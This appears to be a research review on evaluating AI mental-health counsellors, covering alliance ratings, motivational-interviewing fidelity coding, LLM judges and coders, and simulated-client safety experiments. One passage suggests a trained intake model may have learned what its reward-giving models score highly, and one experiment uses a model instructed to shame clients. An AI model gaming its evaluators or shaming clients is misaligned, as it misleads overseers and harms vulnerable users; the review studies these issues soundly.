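A psychiatric intake interview is a first assessment in which the clinician takes a history, checks for danger, and arrives at a provisional diagnosis and plan. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, October 2026), a study led from Google, compared two versions of a small Google model that conducted these interviews by text. One was the standard model, and the team had trained the other by rewarding it for good interviews with simulated patients. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, the same psychiatrist played the patient for both versions without knowing which was which.

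The psychiatrist filled in the WAI-SR after each of the 120 conversations, but marked all twelve statements "not applicable" for 50 of them. Only 21 of the 60 pairs had scores for both versions. In those pairs, the trained version averaged 2.45 and the standard one 2.48. Schmidgall and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. If the two ratings in a pair were unrelated, the data would be compatible with an advantage of about three quarters of a point for either version.

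Fatigue probably does not explain the missing answers, because the WAI-SR came first and the psychiatrists completed most of the questionnaires that followed. They commented that statements about working together on therapy did not apply to a single assessment, but they apparently did not apply this judgement consistently. Seventy conversations had at least one rated statement. If the 21 comparable pairs are all those with ratings for both conversations, they account for 42 of the 70. The other 28 must come from pairs in which a psychiatrist, playing the same patient both times, rated at least one statement after one conversation and none after the other. The standard version's interviews were much shorter, with a median of 8 model turns against 60 for the trained version, which may have affected whether the psychiatrists thought there was anything to rate.

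The "not applicable" option exposed the problem. Without it, the psychiatrists would have had to choose a number, and the study would have produced 120 scores that looked valid. Many conversations with AI counsellors happen only once, for example when someone asks a general chatbot how to get through a panic attack. An alliance score from that conversation may mostly reflect how the user interprets statements about a therapy that never began. Questionnaires about the conversation itself fitted the intake interviews better. The psychiatrists rated the trained version higher for empathy, at 3.39 against 2.89 out of 5, and recorded 82% of the items on a checklist of good communication, against 65%.

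Scores from an LLM judge would have suggested a different result for alliance. In a separate test with simulated patients, a larger Google model scored the two versions on a category that included relationship building and agreement on tasks and goals. The trained version got 0.83 out of 1 and the standard version 0.32. Models from the same family had provided the rewards in training, so some of this gain may come from learning what these models score highly.

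Schmidgall and colleagues tested safety separately, with 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe replies, for instance by hiding a crisis behind an ordinary complaint. The standard version failed to direct patients with life-threatening crises to urgent care in 30.5% of these scenarios, and the trained version failed in 12.9%. The two versions had almost identical alliance scores, so an evaluator with only those scores would have had no reason to choose the safer one. However, the ratings and the failures came from different conversations, so this is not a direct test of whether alliance scores predict safety failures. Many of the remaining failures were omissions, in which the agent never asked the question that would have uncovered the danger, and clients are unlikely to notice those.

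### Other trials of generative agents

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms and Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial to measure alliance, conducted in Israel in 2025. The trial randomly assigned 995 distressed university students to twelve weeks with an AI platform called Kai.ai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai.ai's users ended up 2.17 points better than students in group therapy and 2.15 points better than those on the waiting list. These figures imply that group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did, so Kai.ai's advantage over it is less impressive than it sounds. Depression fell by 1.99 points more among Kai.ai's users than on the waiting list. Post-traumatic symptoms did not differ between the groups.

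Students who reported a better alliance with Kai.ai used it more and improved more. The standardised coefficient for symptom improvement was −0.58 (negative means fewer symptoms). This is much larger in size than the correlations of around 0.2 to 0.3 that are usual for human therapy, although coefficients from this type of model are not the same as simple correlations. Here too, improvement may have raised the alliance ratings. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to the medical news site HCPLive. A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), covers 977 students in the same three groups. It probably describes the same trial, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

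The published summary of the main results does not include adverse events. However, EurekAlert! (2026), which distributes press releases, says that Kai.ai alerts a round-the-clock human support team when it detects acute distress or risk. Data on how often this happened, and whether the students concerned had rated the alliance differently, would be more useful for judging safety than another comparison of averages.

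In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a smaller trial from 2025, 160 adults used either the rule-based Woebot or a version with generative AI for two weeks. This made it possible to compare scripted and generative agents in similar people, which the surveys could not do. Bond scores were similar after three days and after two weeks. Participants had trouble telling the versions apart. 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group identified their version correctly, so about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, if everyone made a guess. If users don't know whether they are reading generated text, their alliance scores can hardly reflect its particular risks.

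After the trial, the researchers reviewed everything the generative version had written and found no failures of its technical safeguards. This is good evidence about what it wrote to these participants in two weeks, but weaker evidence about whether it would miss something a client had written, or how the safeguards would perform in a rare and serious crisis.

### What supervision does to the results

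In most of these trials, staff supported the AI counsellor, so the results for benefit, alliance and harm apply to the software and staff together. If a company keeps the software but removes the staff, the trial's safety results no longer apply to the service.

Supervision can reduce harm directly, such as when someone phones a user who has mentioned suicide. It can also correct errors before they have consequences. Therabot's staff corrected errors only after the user had received the reply, so they could not prevent every harm, but a user who learns the next day that medical advice was inappropriate may not have acted on it yet. Supervision might also change how much users disclose.

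A large service would struggle to staff such checking. At the rate in the Therabot trial, 100,000 users would send 26 million messages in eight weeks. If each message led to one reply that took ten seconds to read, reading the replies would take about 225 full-time staff. They would also have to intervene about 26,000 times. Automatic alerts could reduce the reading. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study, 8% of participants triggered an alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours and found that none required them to contact the participant. But two hours is a long time for someone who has just taken an overdose, and staff who review only alerts would not see the crises that the software failed to flag.

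Supervision also uncovers incidents, so a trial that records many is not necessarily less safe than one that records none. The Therabot team could report 28 interventions because people were reading the replies. In CanRelax, participants had no contact with the researchers unless they needed technical help. This is closer to unsupervised use, but the researchers might never have heard about it if a user had come to harm.

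Researchers cannot ethically leave clients in danger to see what the software does alone. But they can record its reply before anyone steps in, and ask clinicians who do not know what happened next to judge whether that reply would have been adequate. They could then compare those judgements with the client's last alliance rating before the incident, so that the staff's help does not influence the rating.

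None of the trials reported such a comparison, or any other test of alliance scores against adverse events.

| Trial | Alliance measure | Main outcome | How researchers looked for harm | Alliance tested against harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laura, exercise coach | 36-item WAI, days 7 and 27 | Exercise: no difference between relational and plain versions | Not among the measures | No |
| Therabot | WAI-SR | Depression, anxiety and weight concerns: better than waiting list | Staff checked every reply after sending | None reported |
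| CanRelax | 12-item WAI for internet treatment, week 4 | Distress at week 10: slightly lower with better alliance | No count in the alliance analysis | No |
| Psychiatric intake | WAI-SR after each role play | Interview quality: trained version better | Separate tests with simulated patients | No |
| Kai.ai | Students' ratings of alliance | Anxiety: better than group therapy and waiting list | Automatic alerts to a human team | None reported |
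| Generative Woebot | Bond at 3 days and 2 weeks | User satisfaction: similar to rule-based version | Review of all generated text | None reported |

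## Transcripts of AI counsellors coded for motivational-interviewing fidelity

Fidelity coders read what the counsellor said, so they could catch a mistake that pleased the client, whereas an alliance rating can only reflect what the client noticed. Few developers have used fidelity coding. Jha and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Karve and colleagues, which covered 15 studies of AI systems that delivered motivational interviewing. All 15 reported good feasibility and acceptability, but only 6 checked fidelity in any way, more often with an expert's general rating than with the MITI. The other nine had no fidelity check to detect, for example, a chatbot that lectured users about their drinking.

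### Ten models and clients who could not answer back

In March 2026, Jha and colleagues, who treat addiction at a teaching hospital in Bengaluru, India, published a benchmark that applies the whole MITI to ten language models. They picked three proprietary and seven open models from a public leaderboard in May 2025, so all ten are now at least 18 months old.

The team used two sets of transcripts. For the written set, they composed 100 conversations about alcohol or tobacco, based on training videos and their memories of clients, and dropped four after other psychiatrists reviewed them. A psychiatrist then rewrote the counsellor's lines to follow MI as closely as she could, with no time limit. The clinical set was 34 recorded sessions in which an addiction psychiatrist talked with real patients, mostly about alcohol or opioids.

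A program then replaced the human counsellor's lines with a model's:

1. It left the first two exchanges of the transcript as they were.
2. At the next counsellor turn, it gave the model the original transcript up to that point, a description of the case and a long prompt explaining MI.
3. The model wrote one reply, which the program saved in a new transcript.
4. For the following turn, the program went back to the original transcript, including the human counsellor's line, added the client's next words and asked the model for another reply.

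The client's words were therefore fixed, and the model's input never included its own earlier replies. In one clinical session, a patient whose father drank heavily said that he himself had been more into sports. The psychiatrist answered "Okay", and the patient then said he played hockey and badminton. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied instead that the patient had consciously chosen a completely different direction from his father. In the new transcript, the patient's next line is still that he played hockey and badminton.

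This design has the advantage that every model faces exactly the same client. It also avoids simulated clients, which the researchers say tend to be unrealistically agreeable. But the replies could not help or harm the patients, who had finished talking before the models wrote them and never read them. The patient's next line in the transcript stays the same even if a reply would have shamed the patient into silence or persuaded them to mention an overdose. Because the amount of change talk could not vary, the MITI score for cultivating it reflects only the model's apparent effort.

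A clinical psychologist and a psychiatrist coded the transcripts. The psychiatrist had also written the human lines in the written set. The team did not tell the coders who had produced each transcript, but the psychiatrist might well have recognised her own sentences. Any favouritism would probably have helped the human side, so it cannot easily explain why the models did well.

On the written set, all ten models had typical global scores in the "good" range, and eight were at least "fair" on all four summary scores that have thresholds. The team then tested the best three on the clinical set.

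| Clinical set (34 sessions) | Psychiatrist | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 and Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex share of reflections | 39% | 96% to 99% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | 1.2 | 2.8 to 8.7 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 (Gemini), 45 (Gemma), 46 (Grok) |

The researchers also ranked the psychiatrist and the three models for each session by their average rank on the four summary scores and brevity. Gemini came first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7.

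In a further experiment, two other psychiatrists read 288 transcripts from the written set, a third of them with human replies, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written the replies in each. They were right 56% of the time, while always guessing "AI" would have been right 67% of the time. However, the humans had written these replies at leisure. In the clinical set, the psychiatrists could probably have identified the models by the length of their replies alone.

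Jha and colleagues did not examine crisis handling or adverse events. They designed the written conversations to provide opportunities for practising MI, and their prompt gave the models no instructions about suicide, overdose or other emergencies. Patients in the clinical sessions, particularly those using opioids, may have made remarks that called for an urgent response, but the researchers do not report checking for such remarks.

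### Long replies and near-constant reflection

The MITI sets 50% complex reflections as its threshold for "good" and has no upper limit, so a counsellor who never offers a simple reflection still meets it. Part of the models' advantage on this measure comes from their longer replies. One complex reflection makes the whole reply count as complex, so longer replies can raise the score even if no individual sentence is better. If each reflective sentence has a 60% chance of adding meaning, a reply with one reflective sentence is complex 60% of the time, and a reply with three is complex 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³).

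Gemma and Grok also said more than the patients did. Their median replies were more than twice as long as the patients' typical turn of about 19 words, whereas the psychiatrist's median reply was 7 words. MI depends on clients making their own case for change, which is harder when the counsellor talks more than they do. The problem may be smaller in a text chat, because reading 45 words takes less time than listening to them. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that "yeah" may sometimes be more natural and helpful than a complex reflection. Because "yeah" receives no code while a complex reflection improves the score, they accept that the models may have outscored the psychiatrist only because of how fidelity was measured.

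Complex reflections can also be wrong. The patient whose father drank heavily described finding him drunk one morning while his mother was abroad, and Gemma replied that the patient had felt "solely responsible", which he had not said. In a live session, he could have corrected this, and a good counsellor would have welcomed the correction. Here the client's words were fixed, so a wrong guess had no consequences.

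All eight of Gemma's replies in the published excerpt from this session include the words "sounds like". The prompt told the models not to be repetitive, but they could not see their own earlier replies. The study design may therefore have caused the repetition, though a client would still find it tiresome.

For clinical safety, the ratio of reflections to questions matters more than the share of reflections that are complex. Some clients will only say they are in danger if somebody asks, and a counsellor who rarely asks questions will miss them. The highest reported ratio is nearly nine reflections per question. The team's prompt may have contributed to such a high ratio, since it warned the models against ending every reply with a question.

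The 96% share of complex reflections is not evidence of excellent MI. Jha and colleagues themselves call the rate unnaturally high. In the studies of human counsellors that Magill and colleagues pooled, the share of reflections that were complex had almost no relationship with what clients said about change.

Models have also scored lower when the other person could reply. Jha and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with human actors. It averaged 2.5 on the technical global score and 2.7 on the relational one, both below "fair". Jha and colleagues suggest that the study's simpler prompt may explain the difference. It may, but a live conversation is also harder because the counsellor has to deal with the consequences of its own poor replies.

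### The Toronto smoking chatbot

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI counsellor, MIBot, in conversations with people. The team, from the University of Toronto and a Canadian addiction hospital, built MIBot by giving GPT-4o a single long prompt. The prompt began as four sentences, which the team revised in fortnightly meetings where engineers and MI clinicians read MIBot's conversations with simulated smokers and with colleagues pretending to smoke. The clinicians asked for shorter replies, simpler words, fewer assumptions about how much the client smoked, and a slower move towards making a plan.

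In November 2024, the team recruited smokers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 106, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. Each participant chatted with MIBot once, typically for 19 minutes, and rated three things from 0 to 10 before the chat, straight after it and a week later.

| Average rating | Before | Straight after | One week later | Change over the week |
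|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in quitting | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Importance of quitting | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Readiness to quit | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |

Confidence rose by 1.7 points after one short chat, and earlier research suggests that confidence predicts quitting, but the study had no control group. The team chose people largely because their first confidence rating was low. An unusually low rating is partly chance, so some of them would have given a higher number a week later even without the chat. Participants were also paid, which Ali and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more positive. An earlier version of MIBot, which asked scripted questions and generated only its reflections, produced a rise of 1.3. The samples were different, but this suggests that much of the effect, if there is one, does not require a fully generative counsellor.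 The team also asked participants about quit attempts and released the answers with the rest of the data, but did not analyse them in the paper.

An automated coder, described below, judged 98% of MIBot's utterances to be consistent with MI. In a public collection of human counselling demonstrations, the figures were 92% for the good examples and 48% for the bad ones. The 98% is slightly inflated because the team counted every question as MI-consistent, whereas the MISC normally counts only open questions. They argue that the difference should be small because MIBot and good human counsellors seldom ask closed questions.

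MIBot's reflection-to-question ratio was 1.3, within the range of 1 to 2 that the researchers considered proficient. That range comes from the MITI, which counts at most one reflection and one question per reply. The Toronto coder counted every separate thought, so its ratios are not strictly comparable with that range. MIBot's ratios also varied much less than those of the good human examples, with a standard deviation of 0.3 compared with 5.7. In the sample conversation that the team published, nearly every reply comments on what the client has just said and then asks a question. When participants chose words to describe the chatbot, "repetitive" was the most common criticism, although only six of the 106 used it.

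### High fidelity and lower felt empathy

Participants also completed the CARE measure, ten questions about how well a clinician listened, understood and cared, with a maximum score of 50. MIBot averaged 42, while primary care nurses averaged 46 in an earlier study by other researchers. In that study, 48% of patients gave a perfect score, compared with 11% of MIBot's users. MIBot outscored good human examples on coded fidelity, but its users rated its empathy lower than patients rated the nurses' empathy.

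The comparison is loose, because the nurses' patients had different problems from MIBot's clients and had met the nurse in person. Still, two of the questions on which MIBot did worst help explain the gap. One was about whether the counsellor was interested in the client as a whole person. MI coding has no code for remembering personal details, such as a client's worry about a daughter, and a conversation aimed at one target behaviour leaves little room for them. The other question, about making a plan of action together, got the lowest rating. MIBot's prompt included an instruction not to rush into planning, because MI counsellors are taught that early planning can put ambivalent clients off. Following the method may therefore have lowered the client's rating on this question.

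The gap shows that an AI counsellor can score almost perfectly on the fidelity codes and still leave clients feeling less understood than they would with a person. It does not show that fidelity and felt empathy are unrelated. To test that, researchers would have to compare participants whose conversations scored high and low, but MIBot's consistency scores cluster so closely around 98% that they barely differ. An evaluator choosing between several well-prompted agents would have the same difficulty, because nearly all of them would score about as high.

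Neither measure covers safety, but as a precaution the team had a second copy of GPT-4o, called the moderator, read each of MIBot's replies before the client saw it. If the moderator flagged a reply for encouraging the client to keep smoking or to harm themselves, MIBot had to write another. MIBot always produced an acceptable reply within four attempts. The researchers say they designed the moderator to be highly sensitive, though they also instructed it in its prompt to flag a message only if it is "clearly in the category". They do not report how often it flagged a reply.

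The moderator could catch only harmful statements by MIBot. If a client mentioned wanting to die and MIBot responded with a kind reflection about how tiring quitting can be, the moderator, following its instructions, would classify the reply as normal because it encouraged neither smoking nor self-harm. No other part of the system checked whether clients were in danger. The paper contains no test of crisis handling and no adverse-event results, even though the consent form warned participants that thinking about smoking might be stressful and temporarily increase the urge to smoke. The nearest thing to evidence of harm is that about 14% of participants were less confident a week later, most by one or two points. Some of these declines are bound to be due to chance, and the researchers did not examine what happened in those conversations.

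### Fine-tuned and specially prompted models

Developers can also build MI into a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level motivational interviewing for health behavior improvement with LLMs*, had GPT-4 rewrite 2,000 Chinese counselling conversations in the style of MI and trained three small open models on them. Researchers then played clients who wanted, for example, to lose weight, sleep better or use their phones less. Each model conducted ten conversations, and two graduate students coded them with the MITI without knowing which were human. (Jha and colleagues describe this study as having fixed client words, but the coded conversations were live role plays.)

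Hu and colleagues compared the models with 30 human MI dialogues from AnnoMI, a public collection. They call these real dialogues, whereas other researchers who use the collection describe them as demonstration videos. The models' global scores were around 4, close to the human scores. Complex reflections made up 24% to 31% of the models' reflections, against 37% for the human counsellors, and the models' reflection-to-question ratios were 1.1 to 1.3, against 1.4. These shares of complex reflections are far below the 96% that Jha and colleagues found with the same instrument. The two studies used different models, prompts and coders, and coders have to judge whether each reflection adds enough meaning to count as complex.

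Hu and colleagues also calculated the MI-adherent share, which is adherent behaviours divided by adherent plus non-adherent ones. It was 72% to 78% for the models and 73% for the human counsellors. Although these shares are similar, the conversations were very different, because the human dialogues were about three times as long.

| Average per dialogue | Three fine-tuned models | Human counsellors |
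|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 17 to 19 | 58 |
| Affirmations | 11 to 14 | 3.3 |
| Instances of persuading | 2.3 to 3.8 | 1.6 |

The models praised the client in roughly two-thirds of their replies, compared with about one in eighteen for the human counsellors. The models also used persuasion five to eight times as often per exchange. Praise offset persuasion in the total score, so a model that praises clients often can give a good deal of unrequested advice without lowering its score.

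This team did not test crises or record adverse events either. Twelve of the 30 role plays were about losing weight or managing diet, so the team could easily have tested safety by making one of those clients dangerously underweight. In the journal version (June 2026), *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change*, the researchers say they manually removed unsafe replies from the training conversations. This may well have made the models safer, but only a test of the trained models could show whether it did. They call for studies of safety in real settings and describe the models as tools to support human counsellors, not replace them.

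In *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to improve GPT-4 by changing only its prompt. They trained a classifier to tell high-quality from low-quality MI, using the AnnoMI dialogues and extra ones generated by GPT-4. The classifier labelled 53% of human therapists' responses as high quality, compared with 38% of GPT-4's and 47% of GPT-4's with the improved prompt. Although the paper's title describes the responses as therapist-level, GPT-4 with the improved prompt still scored significantly below the therapists.

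Huang and colleagues call the classifier's output "user-perceived quality", but no client rated these responses. In the classifier, giving advice without permission counted most heavily against a response, as MI theory would predict. Oddly, the number of apostrophes, which the researchers took as a sign of informality, mattered about as much as the number of simple reflections.

Their method has a more serious consequence for safety. The classifier gave lower scores to responses containing words about health, the body and substances, which the researchers interpreted as warnings. They therefore wrote a prompt that told GPT-4 to play down health risks, such as those of smoking and drinking, and to ask permission before raising a concern. This is sound MI for an ambivalent smoker who already knows the risks, but a heavy drinker who plans to stop overnight needs to hear about the dangers of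 withdrawal even if they haven't asked. The study did not test such a case and recorded no adverse events. Experiments with simulated clients could test how MI prompts affect harm.

### How software codes a transcript

Human coding is slow, and a service with thousands of conversations a day would need software to do it. The Toronto team's coder, AutoMISC, uses GPT-4o in two stages. It first splits each speaker's turn into utterances that each express a single thought, so "How long since your last drink? Do you feel ok?" becomes two utterances. It then labels each utterance, using up to five preceding turns as context, and gives a short reason for the label. Counsellor utterances can be MI-consistent, MI-inconsistent, a reflection, a question or "other". Client utterances can be change talk, sustain talk or neutral.

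Like the MISC, AutoMISC's instructions classify orders and warnings as MI-inconsistent, so AutoMISC would also score the warm reply to the client with the tablets above the safe one. MIBot's 98% partly measures how rarely it told anyone what to do.

To check the labels, two MI experts and two engineering students without MI training coded ten of the 106 conversations by hand. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

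kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. AutoMISC's kappa with the two experts was 0.63 and 0.58 for counsellor utterances, and 0.63 and 0.69 for client utterances. By the usual convention, this agreement is moderate to substantial, and it is similar to the agreement among the human coders.

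The paper doesn't report a separate kappa for each label, and "MI-inconsistent", the label most relevant to safety, is the hardest to check because it is rare. If about 2% of the 580 counsellor utterances in the ten conversations were MI-inconsistent, as in the full set, the check included only about a dozen examples. AutoMISC could have mislabelled most of them and still achieved a respectable overall kappa. GPT-4o also wrote MIBot's replies, screened them for harm and coded them, so a weakness in the model could affect all three steps.

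The team has since added finer labels to the system. In *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts*, Ali, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that it correctly labels about 82% of counsellor utterances with broad labels but only 68% with fine ones. For client utterances, the figures are 88% and 76%. An evaluator who wanted to find every warning would need the fine labels, which are wrong for nearly a third of counsellor utterances.

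They also used the coder to look for a link with outcomes. Among the 106 smokers, those whose talk shifted more towards change during the conversation tended to have a better outcome a week later (a correlation of 0.28, or about 8% of the variance). This is some of the best evidence that coding an AI counsellor's transcripts can predict client outcomes. But the prediction is based on what the clients said, which the MITI does not count, and the outcome was a survey answer rather than an adverse event.

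### Which codes fail

A study of human counsellors reports agreement for each code. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (August 2026), Cardozo, Brown and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with two trained human coders. The transcripts were Spanish-language practice sessions from a Colombian school programme, in which certified facilitators talked to a chatbot playing a teenager. The sample was only two sessions, with 72 facilitator messages in total, and Cardozo and colleagues present the results as a proof of concept.

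The table lists their figures alongside the agreement between Jha and colleagues' two human coders on 100 written transcripts. That agreement is measured by an intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 as the coders' scores match across transcripts. It is not directly comparable with kappa, but both show which codes are hard to agree on.

| Code | Jha and colleagues: two humans (intraclass correlation) | Cardozo and colleagues: two humans (kappa) | Cardozo and colleagues: GPT-4.1 with each human (kappa) |
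|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.99 | Open 0.70, closed 0.66 | Open 0.69 and 0.66, closed 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Affirmation | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.77 and 0.66 |
| Simple reflection | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.31 and 0.79 |
| Complex reflection | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| Giving information | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Persuading | 0.74 | Not coded | Not coded |
| Seeking collaboration | 0.42 | Not coded | Not coded |
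| Confronting | 0.99 | 0.00 | Not calculable and 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 identified open questions, affirmations and information about as well as a human coder. It found no complex reflections in the 72 messages, while one human coder found four and the other found three. It still agreed with the first coder on 68 messages, or 94%. Because GPT-4.1 never used the label, the agreement expected by chance is also 94%, so kappa is zero. Reporting only the percentage would make GPT-4.1 look excellent at identifying complex reflections.

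The same thing would happen with crises. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a disclosure of suicidal intent, software that never flags anything will match a perfect human reviewer on 99.9% of conversations.

Cardozo and colleagues also had all three coders complete a 21-item checklist of the steps in the programme. The coders disagreed mostly on two of the programme's six stages, including risk assessment, where the facilitator reviews the teenager's substance use and explains how risky it is. In the second session, GPT-4.1 ticked 20 of the 21 items, while the human coders ticked 16 and 17. There were only two sessions, so this difference may be due to chance, but a coder that gives credit for steps the counsellor skipped would be particularly unsuitable for checking safety. The study did not examine crisis handling or adverse events, and it involved no real clients.

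In the coding by Jha and colleagues, agreement was weakest on the codes for seeking collaboration, giving information and persuading. An instruction to call for help can fall under any of these, depending on how the counsellor words it. Even trained people are therefore least consistent on the MITI codes that come closest to recording how a counsellor handled an emergency.

Researchers could deal with rare codes by adding transcripts likely to contain them, as Jha and colleagues did for confronting. Cardozo and colleagues had found only one possible example of confronting, and their human coders disagreed about it, so they could not tell whether it can be coded reliably. Jha and colleagues expected the same shortage because well-prompted models hardly ever confront clients, so they had Gemini write 15 deliberately overbearing counselling transcripts and mixed them in. Their coders then had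 over 300 examples and agreed almost perfectly. A team that wants software to find mishandled crises could likewise add conversations in which clinicians have already marked the disclosure and judged the reply, then report how many of the mishandled ones the software catches.

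## Simulated-client experiments that measure alliance, fidelity and harm together

Coding a transcript for fidelity cannot show what happens to the client afterwards, and researchers cannot ethically send people in danger to an untested agent. They can use simulated clients instead, which are language models playing the person being counselled. In February 2026, Steenstra and colleagues published an experiment that scored the same agents on working alliance, MI fidelity, crisis handling and adverse events. Evaluators need all of these scores together to test whether a good alliance or high fidelity goes with less harm. The drawback is that a language model also simulated the harm.

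### Fifteen clients and six conditions

All the simulated clients had alcohol use disorder. Steenstra and colleagues based them on an earlier analysis of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence, which found five types, from young adults with few other problems to people with chronic, severe dependence. They wrote three versions of each type: one who did not intend to change, one who was considering it and one who was already trying. Each of the 15 clients had an age, a job, a drinking history and other diagnoses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played all of them.

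The clients took part in six conditions:

- *ChatGPT Basic*: a GPT-5 chat model with no instructions except about the length of its replies.
- *ChatGPT MI*: the same model with a long prompt about motivational interviewing and crisis handling.
- *Gemini MI*: Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, with the same long prompt.
- *Character.AI*: the "Psychologist" character on a popular platform where users chat with invented characters.
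- *Harmful AI*: Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions never to show empathy and to make clients feel ashamed.
- *Booklet*: an American government self-help booklet about drinking, which the client read in instalments.

Each condition had 30 courses of treatment, with more courses for the more common types of client. A course lasted up to four weekly sessions and ended early if the client dropped out or died by suicide between sessions. Of the 720 planned sessions, 369 took place. All 30 clients of Harmful AI left after one session.

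### How a simulated client reacts

Each client has ratings from 1 to 5 for ten feelings and attitudes, including hopelessness, craving, confidence in staying sober and the sense of being a burden. Whenever the counsellor sends a message, the model works through five steps:

1. It interprets the message in the light of the client's beliefs. A client who feels beyond help might take advice to stop drinking completely as an impossible demand.
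2. It updates the ten ratings, for example by raising hopelessness from 4 to 5.
3. It writes down a reason for the change, such as that the therapist ignored the client's struggle.
4. It chooses a way of coping, such as changing the subject or talking about the problem in abstract terms.
5. It writes the client's reply.

After the session, the model writes a journal of the client's week and updates the ratings again. A bad reply can therefore affect the rest of the conversation and the following week. This was impossible in the benchmark by Jha and colleagues because the client's words were fixed.

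### Where the scores come from

A language model scores the alliance by filling in the 36-item WAI as the client, based on the client's description, current ratings and transcripts. Another language model scores the transcript with the MITI.

To score crisis handling, one LLM judge checks each client message for suicidal intent, threats to other people, or severe psychological decompensation, such as losing touch with reality. If it finds a crisis, a second judge checks whether the counsellor's reply included each of the four steps in the crisis plan, from assessing the danger to asking for human help. In a test on 40 social media posts, the first judge detected all 20 posts about harming oneself or others but missed three of the ten about decompensation.

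To identify adverse events, a language model reads much the same material as it does to score the alliance. It picks plausible events for the client's next week from ten categories, including relapse, self-harm, conflict with other people and dropping out, and records how much the client blames the counsellor.

The same model therefore produces both the alliance score and the adverse events. If it has learned that people who feel misunderstood tend to relapse, it can give a client both a low alliance score and a relapse. A correlation between the two would then reflect that learned association. A lack of correlation would be somewhat more informative, because the shared source should make the two correlate.

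Steenstra and colleagues checked the simulated clients in two ways. In the first, the model filled in standard questionnaires as each client, and its answers closely matched the intended ratings, with a correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness. But the prompt had told the model how hopeless the client was, so this mainly shows that it can follow a description. In the second, more useful check, nine people who had clinical training or were studying for it read sample sessions. On average, they rated the sessions 3.77 out of 5 for realism and 4.27 for whether the adverse events and journals made clinical sense.

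An event can be plausible for one simulated client and still happen far too often across the group. Outside the Harmful AI condition, simulated clients died by suicide within about a month in 13 of 150 courses of treatment, or nearly 9%. No real alcohol service has a rate close to that. The absolute numbers are therefore useless as forecasts, and only comparisons between agents might be informative.

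### Three measures and four agents

The table shows how much better each agent scored than Harmful AI in the first session, followed by the amount of harm over all sessions. The WAI total runs from 36 to 252 and the relational global from 1 to 5. MI adherence is the share of coded behaviours that are consistent with MI, so a difference of 0.33 is 33 percentage points.

| Agent | WAI advantage | MI-adherence advantage | Relational global advantage | Adverse events | Suicides | Decompensation crises |
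|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 55.79 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 268 | 4 | 13 |
| Gemini MI | 38.21 | 0.82 | 2.70 | 262 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT Basic | 34.66 | 0.52 | 3.10 | 217 | 3 | 7 |
| ChatGPT MI | 31.02 | 0.84 | 3.04 | 362 | 1 | 12 |

With 30 clients per agent, Character.AI was the only one of the four agents to score significantly higher on the WAI than the agent instructed to shame people. All four scored significantly higher than that agent on a shorter alliance scale and on the two MITI measures shown in the table.

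A rank correlation can show whether the agents with better scores also had fewer adverse events. It compares each agent's place on one list with its place on the other:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

For the WAI, the order from best to worst is Character.AI, Gemini MI, ChatGPT Basic, ChatGPT MI. For adverse events, from fewest to most, it is ChatGPT Basic, Gemini MI, Character.AI, ChatGPT MI. Two agents are two places apart and the others match, so the squared differences add up to 8. With n = 4, the correlation is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. The same calculation for the other measures and for the two rarer kinds of harm, with tied agents sharing a rank, gives:

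| Measure | Fewer adverse events | Fewer suicides | Fewer decompensation crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAI | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| MI adherence | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Relational global | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Higher MI adherence appears to go with more harm in the first column and much less harm in the second. An evaluator could therefore support almost any conclusion about MI adherence by choosing which kind of harm to consider.

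Four agents are too few to support a firm conclusion. Of the 24 possible orderings of four items, 18 give a correlation of at least 0.4 in either direction, and even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in 24. The results are also fragile. If Gemini MI had caused seven more adverse events, it would have swapped ranks with Character.AI, and the correlations in the first column would be 0.4, −0.8 and 0.2. The suicide column is based on nine deaths, and Steenstra and colleagues found no significant differences in suicides between any of the conditions.

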